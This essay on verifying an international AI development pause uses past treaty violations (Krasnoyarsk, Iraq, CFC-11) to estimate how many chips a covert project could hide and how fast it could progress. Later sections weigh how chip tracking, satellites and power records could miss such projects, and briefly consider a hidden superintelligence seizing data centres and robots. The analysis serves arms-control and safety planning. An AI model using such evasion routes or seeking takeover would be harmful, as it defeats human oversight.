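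The treaty's wider record looks much better than the Iraqi case. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five recognised powers, three countries that never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined and later withdrew. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

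The treaty doesn't account for all of the difference between nine and 25. Kennedy was arguing for arms control and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb had an American promise of protection, and the United States pressed some friendly governments directly. Chayes and Chayes mention that American pressure in the 1970s stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building plants that could have separated plutonium. The treaty gave such pressure a legal basis, but the United States might have applied it without one.

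### The return of a banned gas

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. From 2010 no country could produce CFC-11 except for a few permitted uses. Governments report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors to check the figures.

CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years and mixes around the globe, so instruments on remote mountains and islands can track the total amount. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American agency that studies the atmosphere, and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the concentration had been falling only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. By then the violation had probably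 been going on for about six years.

Within weeks, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters from the New York Times found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using the gas because it was cheap. In 2019 another group of scientists calculated from measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest with confidence, partly because many industrial regions have no monitoring station downwind.

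The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Most of the remaining emissions are leaks from old foam and equipment. Scientists expect the episode to have only a small effect on the ozone layer. Modelling suggested that it would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by a couple of years at most if the extra emissions ended soon, but by well over a decade if they continued.

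In the late 1980s the world emitted roughly 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, so the illegal increase was less than 4 percent of the peak. An Earth.Org article, *Lessons for COP30*, credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty did well even though it had no inspectors and cheating went undetected for several years. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the emissions, so a small violation did little damage, and stopping it late still prevented most of the harm. Scientists could also monitor emissions by measuring CFC-11 in the air, which no factory could evade because the product itself ended up there.

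### Measuring the effect of treaties

Four cases are too few to show how treaties usually perform. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of all the quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Because one study might measure pollution and another child labour, they converted each result to a common scale that shows how far it differs from no effect.

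In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, team members Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. For example, studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for violating it.

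The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, appeared to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort.

This finding is weaker evidence than it first seems that monitoring alone will not deter cheating. The review excludes agreements between two countries, so it leaves out the ABM Treaty and the other main American–Soviet agreements. The transparency mechanisms it covers include reporting duties that have little in common with counting missiles. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that "no measurable effect" can mean that researchers have not studied a treaty well enough. The studies in the review cover only a small fraction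 of the roughly 250,000 treaties in existence, although *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) asked whether joining the NPT made a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies they listed, six had found less proliferation among members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates this with three imaginary countries. The first never wanted the bomb and joins willingly. The second wants it but joins under pressure, then finds inspections and the threat of sanctions too great an obstacle. The third joins under one government, and a later government wants the bomb but fears that withdrawing would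 reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and those that didn't. They used each country's circumstances in a given year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Among these matched countries, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

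Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, and leaders who privately want a bomb take care to hide it. According to CSIS, tests showed that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the finding. The result could also be biased because members have more reason than non-members to conceal a programme. If some members hid theirs as Iraq did, but were never exposed by losing a war, the figure of 1.14 percent is too low.

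A database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University records 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (April 2026). In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. An international body supplied the inspectors 4.9 percent of the time in these agreements and 47.4 percent of the time in agreements among many countries. International bodies were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

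These figures describe what negotiators agreed to, not whether it worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have rarely used their right to demand a special inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose that under an AI treaty, unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

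### Why high compliance may show little

The problem that Fuhrmann and Lupu faced, that states choose which treaties to sign, affects almost everything written about compliance. In the early 1990s many scholars of international law held that states mostly keep their agreements, with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it meant, because states tend to choose treaties that they can easily keep.

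They compare this mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, so she would have to consider how hard the pieces were before judging the cuts.

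In treaties, difficulty corresponds to what Downs and colleagues call *depth of cooperation*, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each would gain by secretly keeping its own tariffs higher than agreed, so each threatens to suspend the agreement if the other cheats. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat to end the agreement permanently can support a cut of only about 37 percent.

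These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is more general. A shallow treaty can have excellent compliance with almost no enforcement, but that is little evidence of how a deep treaty would fare.

Downs and colleagues find many arms agreements shallow. SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. They make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, citing economists who thought it mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Most of the early cuts came before ratification. The criticism applies less to the later protocol, whose parties moved from a 50 percent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out. But it is still a reason to be careful with the 98 percent figure, because some of that reduction would have happened anyway.

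The INF and START treaties were deeper, and the parties carried them out with little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as counterexamples because the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time. Estimates of what Moscow would have done without the treaties are based on a government that soon ceased to exist.

Trade fits their theory better, because governments strengthened enforcement as trade agreements became more demanding. Under the old rules, the losing country could block a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made approval of rulings and retaliation almost automatic. This may help explain why trade treaties did so well in the 2022 review.

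Studies that begin with violations have the opposite bias. Koch and colleagues chose four cases of cheating and found that the other parties failed to deter it in all four. They admit that their sample may be skewed, but reply that arms control agreements without violations are rare. They also quote the strategist Colin Gray, who gave the most pessimistic version of the selection problem when he wrote that effective arms control was "achievable only between states who do not need them". Gray's claim is too strong, because the American and Soviet governments agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles while they still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

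### Violations without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticised, thought nobody could measure how often states comply with treaties. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead assumed that states tend to keep their promises, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow established rules by habit, and recalculating the value of every commitment would take too much effort.

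On this view, governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Often the treaty's text is ambiguous. The United States, for example, put covers over its missile silos while working on them, although SALT I banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. In other cases a government lacks the ability to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Treaties may also demand social or economic changes that take years, so judging compliance at a single point in time makes it look worse than it is.

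If most violations come from unclear rules or limited capacity, punishment is usually the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes recommend clarifying the rules, helping countries that struggle to comply, and making everyone's conduct easier to see. They think a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than full compliance. They compare this to American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police rarely object. The acceptable level depends on how much each party relies on the others to comply. Governments have been strict about the NPT and more relaxed about the ABM Treaty, which stayed in force throughout the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

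The four cases support this only in part. The Soviet Union and Iraq broke their promises deliberately, and technical assistance would not have helped. Chayes and Chayes themselves describe Krasnoyarsk as an exception among the alleged Soviet violations, most of which were open to argument. The CFC-11 emissions come closest to their account, since private factories were breaking Chinese law and the government was slow to notice or stop them. But the factories broke the law to save money, and inspections and prosecutions preceded the fall in emissions.

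Both sides also cite oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which removed the main reason for discharging oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect. Supporters of the Chayeses' approach attribute this to greater transparency, since an inspector in port can see a tank but could rarely catch a ship discharging oil at night. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because the new rule made violations easy to see and gave governments a penalty they were willing to use.

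The acceptable level of compliance also depends on whether the rule itself is adequate. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

### When one breach could decide everything

An AI agreement that stopped countries from building more capable systems would be very deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because companies and governments are investing enormous sums in building them. Average compliance across past treaties is therefore a poor guide to how often parties would cheat. How quickly past violations were detected is not encouraging either.

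| Violation | Began | Found | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | 1983 | One to two years |
| CFC-11 emissions | About 2012 | 2018 | About six years |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About 1982 | 1991 | About nine years |
| Soviet biological programme | About 1973 | 1989, with suspicions from 1979 | About fifteen years |

In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window starts at twelve months and then shrinks. None of these violations would clearly have been detected within that window. The table may also understate how long detection takes, because it omits violations that nobody has found.

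Late detection was bearable in these cases for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. The radar was unfinished and would have been useless for national defence without many interceptors. CFC-11 does its damage slowly. The Soviet biological programme was in effect a breakout, since it produced weapons long before anyone could respond, but it gave Moscow no decisive advantage over rivals with nuclear weapons. Iraq came closest to a violation that could matter even if it succeeded only once. A single bomb in early 1991 might have changed the war over Kuwait, but a military campaign that other governments had launched for different reasons prevented Iraq from building one.

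Such circumstances would offer much less protection if a hidden AI project could win lasting dominance or cause a catastrophe. The absence of a decisive breach in the past is also weak evidence. These four cases are not a random sample of treaty violations, but even if they were, they would be compatible with as many as 53 percent of violations being decisive. At that rate, four violations in a row would still turn out not to be decisive about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). Historians would also not be writing about treaties in the same way if one of those breaches had ended in a nuclear or biological war.

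The cases are useful mainly for showing what slows a cheater down. The need for secrecy helped slow Iraq's uranium enrichment, and the ABM Treaty could focus on radars that were slow to build and easy to see. An AI agreement could use the same approach only if a covert project also needed something slow to build and hard to hide.

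## How far a hidden AI project could get

A covert AI project needs a large stock of advanced chips, which is slow to build and hard to hide. Inspectors will probably miss some chips, so whether an agreement works depends largely on what a cheater could do with them. The other parties can tolerate a project with a few hundred thousand hidden chips if it would stay many years behind everyone else. But if that project could build a decisive or uncontrollable system within a few years, an agreement that accounts for 99 percent of the world's chips might still fail.

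The AI Futures Project and MIRI have both published estimates of how many chips would escape monitoring, and both think an agreement could survive the loss. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let lawful AI keep improving under supervision, while MIRI would halt that progress. That choice affects how dangerous a hidden project of a given size would be.

### What would escape under Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down together. They pause all training while they locate the world's chips, and from 2030 they let AI improve at an agreed pace in monitored data centres. AI matches the best human experts in 2035, and the parties then hold it at that level, which delays superintelligence until 2040. The authors offer this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Their estimates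 of the chance that it happens run from 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

The search for chips begins with declarations by the largest owners and their suppliers. Hamamoto explains that within a year, every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power (about 2,800 H100-equivalents) has accounted for its holdings. The governments still cannot trace about 1 percent of past sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners scrapped the chips. Half of these missing chips turn up in data centres that satellites have spotted. For the other half, the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

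The best-known figure for the plan is slightly different. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The team's other estimates measure different things, so they only appear to conflict with this one.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of chips | The share that escapes tracking, which Astral Codex Ten treats as the most that China could hide |
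| About 1% of AI computing power | The most that either side could still be hiding after the first year, according to Hamamoto |
| 0.5% of the world's AI computing power | The team's median for what a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal and gave the United States no unambiguous evidence (80 percent range: 0.1% to 1.4%) |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The same median as a number of chips, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project |
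| 500,000 H100-equivalents | The hidden stock in the branch of the scenario where China cheats, when the world has about 200 million |

Alexander's 1.5 percent is close to the top of the 80 percent range, so he seems to be describing something near the worst case. The 500,000 chips in the scenario are only a third of the team's median, so the fictional cheating is fairly modest. The team thinks a covert American project could divert about as much as a Chinese one, but it has studied the American case less.

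American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, give some idea of whether half a percent is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines an estimate based on chips that left legitimate supply chains with one based on the grey market inside China. The smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have already alleged comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

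The 660,000 smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the time, six times the share in Plan A's median. But the smugglers faced fewer obstacles than a treaty cheater would. No foreign inspectors were searching Chinese data centres, and selling the chips inside China is legal. The chips also went to many buyers, who would have to pool them to run one large project. And the world's stock is growing so fast that the same number of chips would be only a third of a percent of the 200 million in the scenario. Still, a government that wanted a secret stock could start with chips that appear in nobody's records.

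### Why Plan A's authors expect slow progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculated that a country with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. To do so, it would have to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

A hidden project would learn more slowly than lawful researchers, mainly because AI research uses a great deal of computing power. Researchers test an idea by training many small models with it, then larger ones, so a laboratory with fewer chips learns more slowly. In the scenario, lawful researchers use about half of the 200 million chips for AI research and development, or 200 chips for every one in the hidden project.

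Lawful projects also keep adding chips, and by 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, 300 times as many as in 2029. A hidden project that acquired nothing new would fall from 0.25 percent of the world's computing power to less than 0.001 percent. The paper therefore recommends that lawful AI improve mainly through larger training runs and as little as possible through better algorithms, since a small project can copy the algorithms but not the training runs. But this growth makes verification harder. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.75 percent of the world's chips in 2029 and 99.999 percent in 2034.

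A cheater under Plan A would also be chasing a moving target, because everyone else's AI keeps improving. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a large one under a complete shutdown. After ten years of quiet work it could be close to automating AI research while the rest of the world had stood still. (Plan A loses some of this protection in 2035, when lawful AI stops at expert level.)

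One reader replied that a cheater needs factories and weapons as well as a clever AI. Under Plan A the world would be full of data centres and robots that a superior hidden AI might take over. If governments had instead dismantled the chip industry, the cheater would have to build its robots and drones from scratch, where others could see and bomb them. This reply is reassuring if superintelligence needs a large industrial base to be dangerous, but less so if an uncontrolled AI could do great harm without one.

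The team has published two estimates of the overall danger. In one, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, a Chinese project that breaks the treaty has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The team concludes that China would do better not to try. The reader objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if the project failed. But China would also slow America down by signing and complying, so this is a better reason to sign than to cheat.

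One author estimates a risk of about 20 percent that, over the first ten years, a covert project will overtake the lawful ones or come close enough to force the other parties to respond. This estimate allows for the possibility that nobody makes a serious attempt. If the chance of an attempt were 50 percent, a 20 percent overall risk would mean that an attempt had a 40 percent chance of getting that far. The author worries more about the deal breaking down, which a colleague thinks is about 50 percent likely in the same period.

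### MIRI's reply to the cheating objection

MIRI expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. It says "nobody knows" how many inspectors would miss, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A country might hide chips before the agreement took effect, or buy large numbers of gaming chips and modify them, although MIRI thinks others would probably notice the gaming chips.

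Under a halt, the lawful stock of chips would not grow, so a cheater would not fall behind it. MIRI relies partly on the cheater's chips wearing out. Chips fail with use, and a covert project could not easily replace them, so its stock should shrink every year. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion suggested that most would break after about five years. If five years is the average life and failures are random, 37 percent of the chips would still work after five years and 14 percent after ten, which would reduce a stock of 500,000 to about 68,000.

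Even the low end of MIRI's guess is a lot of computing power by recent standards. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 hidden chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in nine and a half months, and 500,000 would do so in six days. The 500,000 chips could complete a run a hundred times bigger in about nineteen months.

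A cheater that hid the chips for one large training run would also have to know what to train and how, which may be the greater difficulty. Anything beyond the known methods would take research. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Plan A on that point.

MIRI would restrict the research too. Its draft agreement bans work that makes AI more capable or more efficient, though MIRI admits it has not yet precisely defined such work or settled on a way to verify the ban. It takes some comfort from the small number of people critical to the research. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. MIRI's "gut" estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate.

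That estimate assumes people do most of the research. AI now does a growing share of it at the leading laboratories, so removing 500 people would achieve less than it once did, and a cheater with a copy of a good model could manage with fewer scientists. MIRI gives this as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. Plan A also treats covert projects as a much greater concern if the deal begins after AI has taken over AI research.

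### How fast better algorithms shrink the problem

The main argument against relying on chip limits is that the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a result that takes 600 chips this year would take 100 next year and about 17 the year after. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders have made the same mistake about other recent models, they may be underestimating how fast algorithms improve.

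Suppose that when an agreement takes effect, it would take the entire world's computing power a month to train a dangerous system. (The true requirement is unknown.) A covert project with 0.5 percent of the world's computing power has a two-hundredth of what it needs. If it can use every new method and algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the gap closes when 6ⁿ = 200, where n is the number of years:

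n = log 200 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3.0

After three years, then, the project could train the system in a month.

With no new methods, the hidden project would have to keep its chips running for 200 months, or almost seventeen years. But with an average life of five years, the whole stock would deliver only 60 months' worth of its original computing power before it wore out.

A real project would make some discoveries of its own. In Gan's model, the speed of a country's own research rises with the square root of its computing power. If that rule held here, a project with a two-hundredth of the world's chips would do research about a fourteenth as fast as the world does now, and closing the gap would take about 42 years.

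The answer therefore ranges from three years to four decades, depending on how much the project learns from everyone else. Over most of that range, the number of hidden chips matters less than one might expect. Losing nine-tenths of its chips would set back a project with full access to new methods by only about fifteen months. The difference between 10,000 chips and 500,000, the two ends of MIRI's range, is equivalent to a little over two years of algorithmic progress.

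Chip wear adds little to the wait when algorithms improve quickly. With an average chip life of five years, the wait grows from about 3.0 years to 3.3. But if the methods available to the project improved by less than about 22 percent a year, its chips would fail faster than the computing requirement fell, and it would never catch up. So MIRI's point about wear is strong only if its proposed ban on research also works.

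### Whether small projects can use the new methods

Research on algorithms often takes few chips. MIRI cites a paper that examined important recent innovations and found that researchers had developed about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about eighteen days. MIRI concludes that its chip limits, even if perfectly enforced, would block only about a third of innovation in algorithms, but it describes the evidence as early, with many caveats.

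An idea that works in a small experiment may still fail in a large one, and MIRI's proposal would make large tests harder. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²² operations on monitored chips would have to show inspectors the code, which could use only approved methods. A hidden project therefore could not use monitored chips to test a new idea at scale. But with 10,000 chips of its own, it could run a 10²²-operation experiment every 42 minutes.

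A hidden project may also benefit less from published research than the sixfold figure implies. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, who doubts that a small laboratory could find a shortcut to superintelligence, estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. This is compatible with the finding about 16 chips, because a method can take little computation to discover and still save much computation only in very large training runs. If only a tenth of the gain, measured in factors of ten, were available at the hidden project's size, the three-year wait in the example would become thirty years.

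A cheater might also try to do without AI chips by linking ordinary phones and computers, a possibility considered in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. For now, this is a convincing case against the approach. But three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would reduce the requirement to between 0.02 and 0.05 percent of the world's devices, if the gains carried over to slow home connections.

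Scott Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work, because anybody might be hiding a few scattered machines. He thinks the parties have a few decades before then. They would have much less time if the computing needed for a training run fell sixfold each year, since a run that needs a million chips today would need only sixteen in about six years. Plan A depends on slowing that rate.

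### Publishing research or starving the cheater

Plan A recommends "total research transparency", under which laboratories would publish nearly all their training code and algorithms but keep the finished models secure. Publication would make it harder to keep methods from a hidden project, but it would let outside experts check how developers train each system and let regulators in different countries see whether their rules matched. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods that rivals could copy at once. One author thinks better regulation might be worth giving up several years of slowdown.

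The team has also considered stricter rules. Under "filtered transparency", selected auditors and researchers would work in isolation and release only redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", almost nothing would come out except an occasional yes-or-no signal. One author has estimated how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world under each rule, and how much of all AI progress a covert project could use.

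| Rule | Safety-relevant information made available | Total progress leaked | Algorithmic progress leaked | Years to catch up at today's pace | Years at half that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 90% | 38% | 67% | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Filtered transparency | 40% | 24% | 47% | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Algorithmic security | 0% | 7% | 14% | 21 | 42 |

The estimate of total leakage gives equal weight to algorithms and to training computation, whose results are stored in the finished models. Under full transparency, 67 percent of the progress in algorithms and 10 percent of the models would leak, and the average is about 38 percent. (The team's own table labels the figures for algorithms as the share "defended", but the totals work only if they are the share that leaks.)

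The last two columns extend the example of a project with 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. If 67 percent of a sixfold gain leaks to the project, its methods improve by a factor of 6^0.67, or about 3.3, each year. The project's own discoveries would shorten all these times somewhat.

On these assumptions, full transparency allows a ten-year delay only if the agreement slows algorithmic progress to about 44 percent of today's pace, a gain of 2.2-fold a year instead of sixfold. Transparency is supposed to slow progress by removing the profit from new methods. But Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, has accepted that regulation must do most of the slowing, according to a comment in the AI Futures Project's discussion. Another participant doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half, arguing that they would be overworked, each small improvement would look harmless,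 and no president would risk a diplomatic crisis over one. At half today's pace, the table gives a delay of 8.8 years, slightly short of Plan A's ten-year goal. A tenfold error in the assumed starting requirement would change that delay by almost four years in either direction.

Some critics would restrict publication instead. One compares AI research with military radar, which the United States has protected with secrecy laws since the Second World War. This critic would let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and would have American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories to check compliance. Another participant in the discussion points out that if both governments know a very efficient method, each can use it in secret, and they are the most able to run a large covert project. Secrecy would be better at keeping the method from criminals and other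 countries.

Another participant would restrict the supply of chips much more tightly and leave algorithms unrestricted, which in many cases might gain 15 to 30 years. Governments are better at controlling machines than ideas, and fewer chips would also slow research on algorithms. But lawful projects would have less computing power for safety research, and a hidden stock of chips of a given size would be a larger share of the total.

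### What would settle the dispute

The most useful thing to measure is how much of the yearly efficiency gain a small project can use. Researchers could train models with 2023 and 2026 methods, at several sizes up to what a few thousand chips can handle, and compare the savings at each size. If the savings nearly disappeared at small sizes, publishing algorithms under Plan A would be much less worrying. If a project with a few thousand chips got the full benefit, even MIRI's lowest guess would be alarming.

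A laboratory could also measure how much a shortage of chips slows research by giving some teams a hundredth of the usual computing budget, keeping recent discoveries from them, and counting how many they rediscover. The teams could consist of AI systems, provided their training data did not contain those discoveries. The square-root rule in Gan's model is an assumption, and replacing it with a measured relationship could change the 42-year figure a great deal.

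Other gaps are easier to fill. Large data centres must already have records of how often their chips fail, and these could replace the guess of five years. Manufacturers could compare their sales with the chips in known data centres to see how many are already missing. This could narrow estimates such as Epoch AI's, which puts the number smuggled into China alone at between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

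None of this would reveal how much computing power a dangerous system needs. The most direct test would be for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a cheater could have. The results would show roughly how far a covert project might have got. MIRI has mixed feelings about this idea, which it sometimes sees as ordinary security testing and sometimes as a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". If the shadow project succeeded, the authorities would have built what the agreement was meant to prevent.

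## How likely and how soon a hidden AI project would be caught

A covert project might need three years or several decades to become dangerous, depending largely on how much it learns from everyone else. Whether the other parties catch it in that time depends on its size and on where they look. They can track chips from the factory, search for unusual buildings and electricity use, or find someone who knows about the project and is willing to talk. Each of these methods misses some projects, and a government that plans to cheat will try to design its project to evade them.

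### Following the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide monitoring into three tasks: stopping forbidden work on known chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms let developers do dangerous work with less hardware.

New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record every chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present because it would be too large and complex.

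That leaves the chips that companies sold before the agreement. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. More work could probably reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Governments with access to the manufacturers' private sales records could presumably trace more. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A public search for large AI data centres has so far identified buildings that house only 15 percent of the world's chips.

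Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to show that none leave. Future chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

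### What satellites and power records can show

A hundred thousand H100s and their servers draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. The equipment that removes the heat distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, though smaller sites need less of this equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
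|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large cooling plant, which would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW or a little more | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their main evidence is an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, since a method that finds half of such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

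Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure depends on a single public analysis, which shows that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected but does not show that smaller sites cannot. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a site is deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden.

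Electricity records have similar limits. AI chips often run day and night, so a data centre's demand is high and unusually steady. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency-mining sites. A hidden cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, and its records would not show a site that generated its own power.

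Satellite images can help check what owners and officials say. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the construction visible in the images. It concludes that permits, official timelines and company publications are not enough on their own.

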